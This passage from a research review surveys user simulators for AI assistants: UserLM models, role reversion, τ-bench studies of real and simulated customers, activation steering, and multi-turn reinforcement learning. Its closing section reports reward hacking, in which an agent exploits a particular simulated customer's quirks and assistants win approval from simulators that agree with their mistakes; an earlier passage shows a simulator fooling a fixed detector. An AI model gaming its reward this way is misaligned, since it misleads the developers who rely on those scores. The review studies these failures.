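In programming, the two simulators revealed about the same share of the task, and the assistant's score fell by only seven points. In maths, UserLM-8b revealed much less than GPT-4o, and the score fell by 39 points. The overall averages imply that only about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems, yet these accounted for roughly 70% of the total drop.

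Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, so if the user never mentions one of the numbers, the assistant can solve the problem only by luck. Naous and colleagues report the average share of information revealed, but not how many conversations were incomplete. If the incomplete conversations lacked two-fifths of the information on average, they would make up about 59% of all conversations, enough to explain the whole drop in maths performance.

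Invented demands are less likely to explain most of the drop, since they were about equally common in both kinds of task. UserLM-8b added test cases, chose function names or banned certain commands. Real users do this too, but here the tests for a correct answer came from the original task, so a program that met an invented demand could fail. This may account for some of the seven-point drop in programming.

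The researchers also restricted what UserLM-8b could write, because its unfiltered messages weren't good enough for the experiment. They blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, disabled the end-of-conversation token and rejected messages that repeated the intent or an earlier message word for word. They also rejected messages longer than 25 words, since longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. That limit makes the assistant's job harder, and it came from the researchers rather than from what the model had learned from users. Disabling the end token probably made the job easier, because the simulated user couldn't end the conversation early.

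### UserLM-2.0 and a comparison with real users

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared UserLM-8b with real users. They took 2,000 intents from a newer and larger version of WildChat and split each into one to seven sub-goals, the separate pieces of information the user wants to convey. The real users had conveyed 96% of their sub-goals, and UserLM-8b conveyed 64%. The human figure is high partly because the sub-goals came from the users' own conversations, but the comparison still suggests that UserLM-8b leaves out more than real users do. In one example, it ended a conversation before stating all of its sub-goals, which is the problem Kong and colleagues had feared with an end token.

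Prompted assistants erred in the other direction. In conversations of up to six turns, two of them gave 70% to 77% of their sub-goals in the first message, while real users gave 56%. GPT-4o's score with real people might therefore lie between 57.4% and 74.6%, but testing this would require people to work through the same tasks with it.

Gul and colleagues also trained a successor, UserLM-2.0. They kept only conversations with at least two user turns, which left 199,249, and used most of them for role-swapped fine-tuning. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model talked to an assistant and received a reward for each conversation:

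reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies its intent, repeats an earlier message word for word, or starts to write as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the model's messages convey. Termination adds 0.2 if the model ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal and subtracts 0.2 if it ends it too soon. Naturalness is 1 if a small detector network classifies the messages as a real user's, and 0 otherwise.

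The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps because a model can learn to exploit a fixed one. With a fixed detector, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that fooled that detector, but other detectors easily recognized its output. Asking a language model to judge naturalness didn't work well either.

Gul and colleagues compared simulators by counting valid conversations. A conversation was valid if the simulator passed the quality check, ended the conversation itself, conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals and passed as human on at least one of three detectors.

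| Simulated user | Sub-goals conveyed (%) | Convinced a detector (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| USP | 63.2 | 43.7 | 5.0 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

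SFTUser-14B comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where its main purpose was to train better assistants. UserLM-2.0 produced more than three times as many valid conversations as any earlier simulator, but when requests had seven sub-goals, 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

Reinforcement learning also made UserLM-2.0 easier for specialized detectors to recognize. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector on each simulator's output. These detectors gave UserLM-2.0 an average probability of 9% of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning. The model still passed as real more often overall, mainly because its score on Pangram rose. The training improved its ability to convey a task, but it also seems to have left a pattern that a specialized detector can find.

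These results weaken two of the conclusions from 2025. UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and did better than UserLM-8b even before reinforcement learning. A base model is clearly not essential, but the comparison doesn't show that assistants are better starting points, because the training data also differed. The results show no steady decline in simulation quality as assistants improve. GPT-5.6-Sol was the best of the prompted assistants, while the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced fewer valid conversations than the small Qwen3.5-9B.

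### Simulated users that rate the assistant

A user may be dissatisfied with an answer without saying so. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to write a hidden assessment of the assistant before each follow-up message. The assessment contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the user will criticize the assistant, praise it or do neither. WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote assessments for 238,636 of their messages. It labelled 14% of the messages as criticism and 1% as praise.

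The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 base models of three sizes. At the largest size, 27 billion parameters, the assistant version prompted to play the user had a perplexity of 15.26 on real users' messages. Role-swapped fine-tuning on real users' messages lowered this to 3.30, and adding the hidden assessments lowered it to 3.11. These numbers aren't directly comparable with UserLM's because the test messages and tokenizers were different.

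Training on intents mattered less for perplexity in this study. With hidden assessments, the 27B model had a perplexity of 3.06 without an intent and 3.11 with one. The test covered only messages after the first, when what the user wants is usually clear from the conversation. The intent did help the model criticize the assistant at the same points as real users, raising its F1 score from 62.83 to 69.91.

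On that measure, the model with ordinary role-swapped fine-tuning scored only slightly higher than the prompted 27B assistant (73.77 against 72.39), and prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 78.95. Gemini may have had an advantage because it also wrote the labels and judged the simulators' messages. But among the prompted Gemma assistants, scores rose steadily with size. Larger assistants may therefore be better at deciding when a user would complain, even if they don't write like users.

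A better test of the hidden ratings uses 909 conversations that real people had rated. The trained 4B model's average rating had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for the prompted 4B assistant. At 27B, the correlations were 0.38 for the trained model and 0.34 for the prompted assistant. The trained model's hidden ratings can also serve as the reward when training an assistant, without a separate judge.

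### Safety and human-sounding text

Because UserLM-8b was trained from a base model, it probably never went through the safety training that assistants receive, and Naous and colleagues warn that it may be more likely to produce toxic language. Wang, Li and colleagues also warn that USP's training conversations may include violent or discriminatory messages. They advise against putting sensitive terms in its profiles, because these could make both the simulated user and the assistant behave in extreme ways.

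Microsoft recommends its UserLM-8b model only for research and advises against commercial use without further testing. The company designed and tested it only in English and made no systematic effort to protect it against instructions hidden in its input. Gul and colleagues also caution that a model trained on real conversations could repeat private information from them.

A model that writes convincingly as a person could also help someone pass off automated messages as human. Naous and colleagues noted in 2025 that detectors had difficulty recognizing UserLM-8b's text and called for research on better ones. Detection has since improved, at least for longer samples. In the 2026 comparison, a newer version of Pangram classified 40% of UserLM-8b's text as human, compared with 85% of real users' text. Detectors trained on each simulator's own output did better. On average, they gave UserLM-8b's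 conversations a 13% probability of being real, compared with 96% for actual users' conversations. Such a detector needs samples from the simulator it targets, so it offers less protection against an unreleased model.

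## Why assistants asked to play the user return to assisting

Role reversion occurs when a model prompted to play the user goes back to behaving like an assistant. Naous and colleagues saw it when GPT-4o, in the user's role, answered its own multiple-choice questions. A model playing the passenger with the cancelled flight might start explaining the refund rules. Often the change is smaller, and the passenger remains a passenger but writes long, courteous messages and never loses patience. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instructs its judge model to penalize such habits, including asking "How can I help?", polishing the writing of terse users, and packing several of a real user's requests into one turn. When the other party is an assistant, reversion can look the same as echoing, in which a model takes on its partner's role.

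### Early reports and remedies

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in the making of UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million synthetic conversations. One copy of ChatGPT wrote the user's messages and another wrote the replies. When the first copy received only the conversation so far, it tended to act as the assistant, which the researchers called "role exchange". This is unsurprising, since nothing in its input told it to be the user. The researchers added instructions to adopt various user personalities and, for writing tasks, a reminder of what the user wanted. They also deleted overly polite lines such as "Thank you" from the finished conversations. They don't report how often role exchange happened with or without the added prompts, so it's unclear how well the prompts worked.

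An explicit instruction to play the user didn't always keep a model in that role. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a test of how well models use tools, one simulated user "became an assistant instead" despite its prompt. The researchers found that the model struggled with the idea of reversing roles, so they told it that it was talking to another user, "User B". They also gave it sample dialogues and a list of what the user did and didn't know, without which errors were much more frequent. In *ISE* (2026), Luo, Zheng and colleagues still listed a gradual slide into assistant-style language among the problems of simulated users, and they imposed four rules of behaviour on their own simulator to suppress it.

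### Real and simulated customers

Much of the recent evidence comes from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers instead. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on these tasks with the same agent. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

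| Share of the customer's turns (%) | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Polite | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

People were also more likely to accuse the agent of something or demand that it waive a fee, whereas simulators politely suggested an alternative.

To compare simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored each feature with the Dice coefficient:

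score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, so a perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. The researchers combined such scores into four measures of behaviour, then averaged these with two that compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customers rate it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

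The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers also rated the agent higher than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Their messages were about as long as people's, so politeness differed more consistently than length across the two studies. The choice of simulator also affected the agent's success rate, which for GPT-4o ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

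The agent did worse with simulated customers than with real people on some tasks and better on others. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, with three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of runs. Some of the improvement on the failed tasks would probably appear in a second set of simulated runs too, because five failures in a row are partly bad luck. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain by luck. The simulator was a worse substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, with average gaps between simulated and real success rates of 20.3 and 11.7 percentage points respectively.

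In both studies, paid participants followed written instructions, and real customers may be less patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, real customers deliberated 45% of the time, while simulated customers did so 75% of the time. The simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy.

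### Matching individual users

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on a maths problem or a document. They then had GPT-4o play the same users. In the maths conversations, its messages averaged 87.6 words, compared with 15.5 for people. Giving it a profile of each user's habits cut the average to 23.5 words. The profiles also made the simulator more useful for comparing assistants, raising the rank correlation between ratings from simulated conversations and people's own ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But a program had extracted each profile from the conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce. The gains therefore show that GPT-4o can imitate a user it has a description of, but they don't show that it can invent a realistic one.

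In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 user profiles from WildChat. Each contains up to 15 commands, such as to write "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the user's messages. In one case, a student had asked for three things the government does, using "u" for "you" and no punctuation. Without a profile, GPT-4o began the request with "Hi there! I'm looking to understand more about the roles of government". With the profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things" and ended with "easy words pls".

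In 600 such comparisons, a judge model assessed whether the simulated and real users matched on five dimensions. With profiles, the overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles, while the average for the other four dimensions, covering personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing, rose from about 7% to 33%. This test is stricter than the one in SimulatorArena because Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the test conversation. Writing style remained the hardest to reproduce, at 26.2%, even though GPT-4o had instructions not to clean up the writing.

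Assistants prompted to play users can write shorter messages than real users but keep the conversation going longer. In a WildChat comparison in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), prompted simulators averaged 68 to 92 words per turn, while real users averaged 113. Real users' longest messages were also much longer, perhaps because people paste in documents. Most of the simulators averaged between 6.45 and 8.62 turns per conversation, compared with 4.31 for real users.

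A high benchmark score doesn't rule out a serious fault in a user simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users and checked whether existing measures gave them lower scores. One version approved broken work, and another helped the agent debug its code, which is close to role reversion. Measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, and those from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. Some combined scores even favoured the simulators that accepted broken work. The test used long projects such as building web apps, so the measures may work better on the customer-service tasks they came from.

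### The user role vector

All these comparisons concern what a simulator writes. Jeong and colleagues instead looked for the assistant's influence in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a token. They wanted to find a direction in these numbers that separates the user's role from the assistant's.

The researchers began with 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming or cooking. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, reflected on each conversation once as the user and once as the assistant. In a conversation about congratulating a graduate, for instance, the user's reflection was about why sincere recognition matters, while the assistant's was about how it had adapted its advice to the request. They repeated this with three wordings of the prompt and discarded reflections that didn't take the assigned perspective.

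Next, they ran the model on each reflection and recorded its activations at the first token. For one layer, the user role vector is the average difference between the two perspectives:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(dᵢ, user) − h(dᵢ, assistant)]

Here dᵢ is a conversation, n is the number of conversations, and h is the list of activations for the reflection from the given side. Because both reflections are about the same conversation, subtracting one from the other should largely cancel out the topic and leave what changes with the role.

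To steer the model, the researchers added this direction to its activations at every token while it read and wrote:

h′ₜ = hₜ + α ‖hₜ‖ v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. With α = 0.3, the strongest setting in the main experiments, the model's state at that layer moves towards the user's side by 30% of its own length. A negative push moves it towards the assistant's side.

### What steering changes

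Jeong and colleagues first had the model write requests for 100 goals, without telling it to act as a user. A judge model rated each request from 1 to 5 on how brief and informal it was and whether it left some information for later. The average rating rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 with the strongest steering at layer 11. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the model wrote a request for help in two short sentences when steered towards the user. When steered towards the assistant, it asked for help "by first laying out all components and hardware" and then described the remaining steps up to the final tightening of the screws, so the request already contained most of the answer.

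Thirty participants also rated a sample of requests, and their average score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the strongest setting. The vector came from polished reflections, not casual messages, so it seems to capture more than a writing style. However, strong steering also made the model copy more of the goal's wording. Naous and colleagues found that real users rarely repeat their intent this way, so part of the higher score may reflect short messages that restate the task.

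The vector pointed away from most of 20 traits typical of assistants, most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative, but slightly towards a few others, such as patience and deference. The similarities were modest in both directions, so being a user is not simply the opposite of being helpful.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether steering makes a model more likely to give up. They took 735 eight-turn WildChat conversations and asked the model after every turn whether the user would now leave. With steering, the share of conversations in which it predicted an early exit rose from 48% to 67%, but it didn't get better at recognizing when users would leave. All of these users had stayed until the eighth turn, so every prediction of an earlier exit was wrong. The model named the correct turn in at most 5.9% of cases, while choosing one of the eight turns at random would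 be right 12.5% of the time.

Steering had a similar side effect in SimulatorArena's maths conversations, where the prompt told the model to play a confused student:

| Share of the student's messages (%) | People | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Showing a misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Making a mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
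| Asking for clarification | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

With the strongest steering, these behaviours were on average 17.9 percentage points more common than among people. The gap was already about 7 points without steering, because the model asked for clarification twice as often as people did. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate but doubled the number of mistakes.

A good description of the user worked much better than steering. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real user, steering raised the score from 2.61 to 2.73. A prompt that gave a profile and a target message length, and let the model reason before writing, scored 3.50. Adding strong steering to profile prompts made the results worse, because it pushed the different simulated users towards the same generic user.

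The vector may be more useful for monitoring. Across 3,150 unsteered conversations, simulators with higher activation along it resembled real users more closely, with a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for message length. In 100 longer conversations, activation fell over successive turns with all four prompts, which fits the gradual slide Luo and colleagues describe. But activation does not directly measure realism. Activation was lower with prompts that included a profile of the user's writing style than with prompts that gave only a goal, although such profiles had made GPT-4o more realistic in RealUserSim.

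### Competing explanations

Dou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model's training as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which also reported the persona drift described earlier, illustrates the effect of this training. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles and looked for the main direction in which the activations differed between roles. The models' default Assistant was almost at one end, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer, while roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. When a prompt asked for a role near the Assistant's end, such as a lawyer, the models typically still identified themselves as AI.

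Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training moves a model towards the assistant character but ties it there only loosely. This seems at odds with the way models playing the user keep returning to that character. The subject of the conversation may explain the difference, since models drifted from the character mainly in emotional or self-reflective conversations, and simulated users mostly talk about well-defined tasks.

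A character learned in training explains why so many of the errors lean towards politeness, cooperation and persistence. The user role vector supports this account, since it points away from most assistant traits and changes the model's behaviour. But Jeong and colleagues extracted it from models already trained as assistants, so it can't show how much of the bias post-training created. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma as in the finished assistant, which suggests that some of the contrast between characters comes from pretraining on ordinary text.

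Weak instruction following better explains the behavior of some smaller models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four such models that others had trained to simulate users or write like people, and none matched real customers. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It started from a base model, so it had no assistant training to return to. The researchers attribute the low scores to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. UserLM-8b had learned from short statements of intent, while τ-bench gives detailed instructions.

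Large assistants have a different problem in that they often follow the task more exactly than people do. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and found the customer responsible for 62% of the failures. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the figure was 40%. Large assistants can also follow instructions too eagerly. Zhu and colleagues found that assistants told to be an upset customer may add stage directions such as "sniffling". When they removed these descriptions of behaviour from τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings about real customers. Some features moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

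The remaining explanation is that post-training usually leaves users' words out of the loss, so assistants are trained little on writing them. In *Controllable User Simulation*, a model fine-tuned on user data no longer prolonged conversations. It averaged 3.55 turns, slightly fewer than real users. But a length limit also cut a prompted simulator's average from 8.62 turns to 4.45, so the assistant could produce conversations of a realistic length, though it didn't by default. The large gains from user profiles also suggest that the assistant's apparent inability to play the user is partly a lack of information about which user to play.

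It is hard to tell whether assistants revert because of their trained-in character or because they lack practice at writing the user's turns, since a model that has practised only the assistant's turns will probably sound like an assistant in any role. UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant and still learned to play the user, so training can overcome an assistant's character. A direct test would train two assistants from the same base model on the same conversations, counting the user's words in the loss for only one, and then ask both to play the user. If both reverted equally often, lack of practice would be an unlikely cause.

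## How the choice of simulated user changes the assistant trained against it

An assistant trained against an unusually polite and forthcoming simulated user may learn habits that work only with people like that.

### Reinforcement learning over a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning that rewards single replies does little to encourage an assistant to ask questions, because a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the outcome of the whole conversation.

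Take the passenger with the cancelled flight. The program gives the simulator a hidden intent, such as reaching Lisbon by Friday. The simulator and the assistant take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a length limit. A judge model, which can see the intent, then scores the result. Training changes only the assistant, and it aims to maximize the average score:

J = E[R(I, u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ)]

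As before, I is the intent, uₜ is a user message and aₜ is the assistant's reply. R is the judge's score, and E denotes the average over conversations. The assistant sees only the turns and has to work out the intent. A common training method, GRPO, runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Replies from conversations with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely.

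The simulator determines which situations the assistant practises. Suppose the assistant can either ask a passenger four questions at once or propose a flight and invite corrections. Asking the questions scores 9 points with a passenger who answers all of them and 4 with one who writes "just get me there". Proposing a flight scores 7 with both. If a share p of passengers answer everything, the questions score 9p + 4(1 − p) on average, which is more than 7 when p is above 0.6. With a simulator that answers everything 95% of the time, training will favour the questions (8.75 against 7). If only half of real passengers answer everything, the proposal would serve them better on average (7 against 6.5).

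### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, developed an influential version of this training. To score a reply, they let the conversation continue from it several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and average the results. Each simulated conversation receives this reward:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success measures how closely the final document, program or answer matches a reference. The second term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The simulation runs only a few turns ahead to save computation.

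In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. The original model immediately writes one that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model asks about such choices first. Its question adds nothing to the task-success score at that moment, but it scores much higher than the immediate answer when the conversation is simulated two or three turns ahead.

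Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways: imitating the highest-scoring replies, learning to prefer better replies over worse ones, and continuing to train on new simulated conversations. With simulated users, the share of maths problems solved rose from 11.0% to as much as 16.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

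Training against a prompted simulator can therefore help real people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar result for UserRL, a set of training environments with simulated users. A mid-sized open model trained in them outperformed proprietary models, and tests with people confirmed the improvement. But Wu and colleagues used only one kind of simulator, so their study can't show whether a more realistic one would have produced a better assistant.

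### An experiment that changes only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as assistants against four simulators, all of which used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | Written by the model | Written by the prompted model |
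| Role-player with real openings | From a WildChat user | Written by the prompted model |
| Role-player with personas | From a WildChat user | Written by the prompted model, with a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing |
| Fine-tuned simulator | From a WildChat user | Written by the model after role-swapped fine-tuning on WildChat |

The basic role-player's prompt came from CollabLLM and told the model to make little effort, give vague requests and occasionally make mistakes.

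Conversations had up to five rounds. Two judge models rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward. A training run took about three days on eight GPUs and produced roughly 100,000 conversations.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one, and continued the conversation from it for at least five turns. Ties counted as half a win:

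| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player vs untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with basic role-player | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

"Untrained" here means the assistant before this reinforcement learning. Participants often found the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator more personal and more attentive to context, but some thought it too wordy when they wanted something short.

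The first result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, where training with a prompted simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. CollabLLM used a larger assistant, a different model as the user, and a reward for task success, brevity and engagement rather than general helpfulness. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither study tested them separately, so the first result doesn't show that training with role-players never helps.

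The participants also didn't test the two better role-players. Unlike the basic role-player, the fine-tuned simulator had real opening messages, so the 57.3% reflects both the openings and the fine-tuning.

### Results on WildBench

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat users, allows a fuller comparison. Each task has a checklist of about eleven requirements, and the assistant that meets more of them wins the comparison. Suh and colleagues used three judge models that were not used in the training.

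| Assistant | Win rate against the untrained assistant (%) | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 51.1 |
| Trained with basic role-player | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Trained with role-player with real openings | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Trained with role-player with personas | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 68.4 | 61.5 |

The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more requirements than the one trained against the basic role-player. Real openings account for 3.0 of these points and personas for another 1.1. The other 3.8, about half of the advantage, come from the fine-tuned simulator's later messages and remain against the best role-player, the one with personas. In direct comparisons, the assistant from the fine-tuned simulator beat the one from the basic role-player 63.9% of the time and the one from the best role-player 58.5% of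 the time. With people, the gap to the best role-player would probably also be smaller than the 57.3% suggests.

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator met a larger share of requirements than the one trained against the basic role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. In maths and programming, the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant also showed no significant change in numerical accuracy, code correctness or adherence to a requested length and format. Training against the fine-tuned simulator seems to have changed how the assistant deals with users without changing how well it solves problems.

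Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5B assistant, and the simulators ranked in the same order. The assistant's win rate against its untrained version was 54.9% after training with the basic role-player and 67.0% after training with the fine-tuned simulator.

A method without any simulator did nearly as well. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to real WildChat conversations, with the same judges providing the reward. On WildBench, it won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie, and 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons with those trained against role-players. The benchmark suits this method because it tests only the next reply in an existing conversation, so an assistant gets no credit for asking an early question that improves later replies. Even so, the results mean that a simulator has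 to be quite realistic to justify the extra computation.

### Larger simulators

| Simulator | Win rate of the resulting assistant against the untrained one (%) |
|---|---|
| Role-player with personas, Qwen2.5 14B | 61.3 |
| Role-player with personas, Qwen3 14B | 60.0 |
| Role-player with personas, Qwen3 32B | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 14B | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 32B | 75.0 |

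More capable role-players did not significantly improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that these models write more fluently without becoming more like real users. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help, which the researchers attribute to better prediction of real users' messages. But the assistant's gains don't closely match the drops in perplexity on those messages. When the simulator grew from 7B to 14B, perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22, but the assistant hardly improved. From 14B to 32B, perplexity fell only to 4.01, and the win rate rose by 6.6 points.

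Part of the jump may be luck. Suh and colleagues trained each version of the assistant once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Variation between runs can be large. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of booking agents, found that three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points. The advantage of fine-tuned simulators over role-players is better supported, because it appeared with both assistants and with people.

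The advantage was much smaller when Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5B assistant against 4B simulators, as part of their work on hidden ratings. All their simulated conversations started with a real user's message:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 28.8 |
| Prompted assistant | Separate judge | 39.8 |
| Prompted assistant | The simulator's own ratings | 40.5 |
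| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with hidden ratings | Separate judge | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with hidden ratings | The simulator's own ratings | 41.4 |

With a separate judge, the ordinary fine-tuned simulator was only 0.8 points better than the prompted one, about as much as the prompted one's score varied between repeated samples. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, with a 1.5B assistant and real openings, the difference was 5.1 points. The smaller gain may be due to the smaller simulators, and to Naous and colleagues rewarding every turn rather than the whole conversation. The clearest benefit of the hidden ratings was that training without a separate judge needed less than half the computation.

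### Unfamiliar simulators and exploitation

An assistant might earn a high reward by exploiting quirks of the simulator it was trained against. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired their assistants with other simulators, including a second fine-tuned simulator trained on newer WildChat conversations. The scores below come from model judges, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with role-player with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
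|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points with its own training partner but only about 12 with the second fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 with both. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the assistant trained with it and the one trained with the role-player with real openings also grew as conversations went on.

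Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheap substitute for studies with people. The tests correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, but they exaggerated the improvement. The assistant trained against the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with a simulator it hadn't been trained against, yet people didn't prefer it. Part of this discrepancy may be because the simulated conversations covered many more topics than the human study. The judges may also reward things that people don't notice.

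*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides more direct evidence of exploitation, with a larger model. It trained a 32B Qwen agent on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and varied only the customer's temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The customer was very predictable at a temperature of 0.1, and its wording varied more at 1.0.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in tests, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, so it hadn't simply forgotten how to do the tasks. The agent trained with the more varied customer eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

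The reward in *LOGIGEN* came from a program that compared the final database with the correct one, so the agent couldn't have raised it by flattering a judge. The researchers think the agent learned phrases that got extra hints or favourable answers from that particular customer. The scores fit this explanation but don't show which phrases the agent used. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant can also win approval without completing the task if the simulator tends to agree with the assistant's mistakes.

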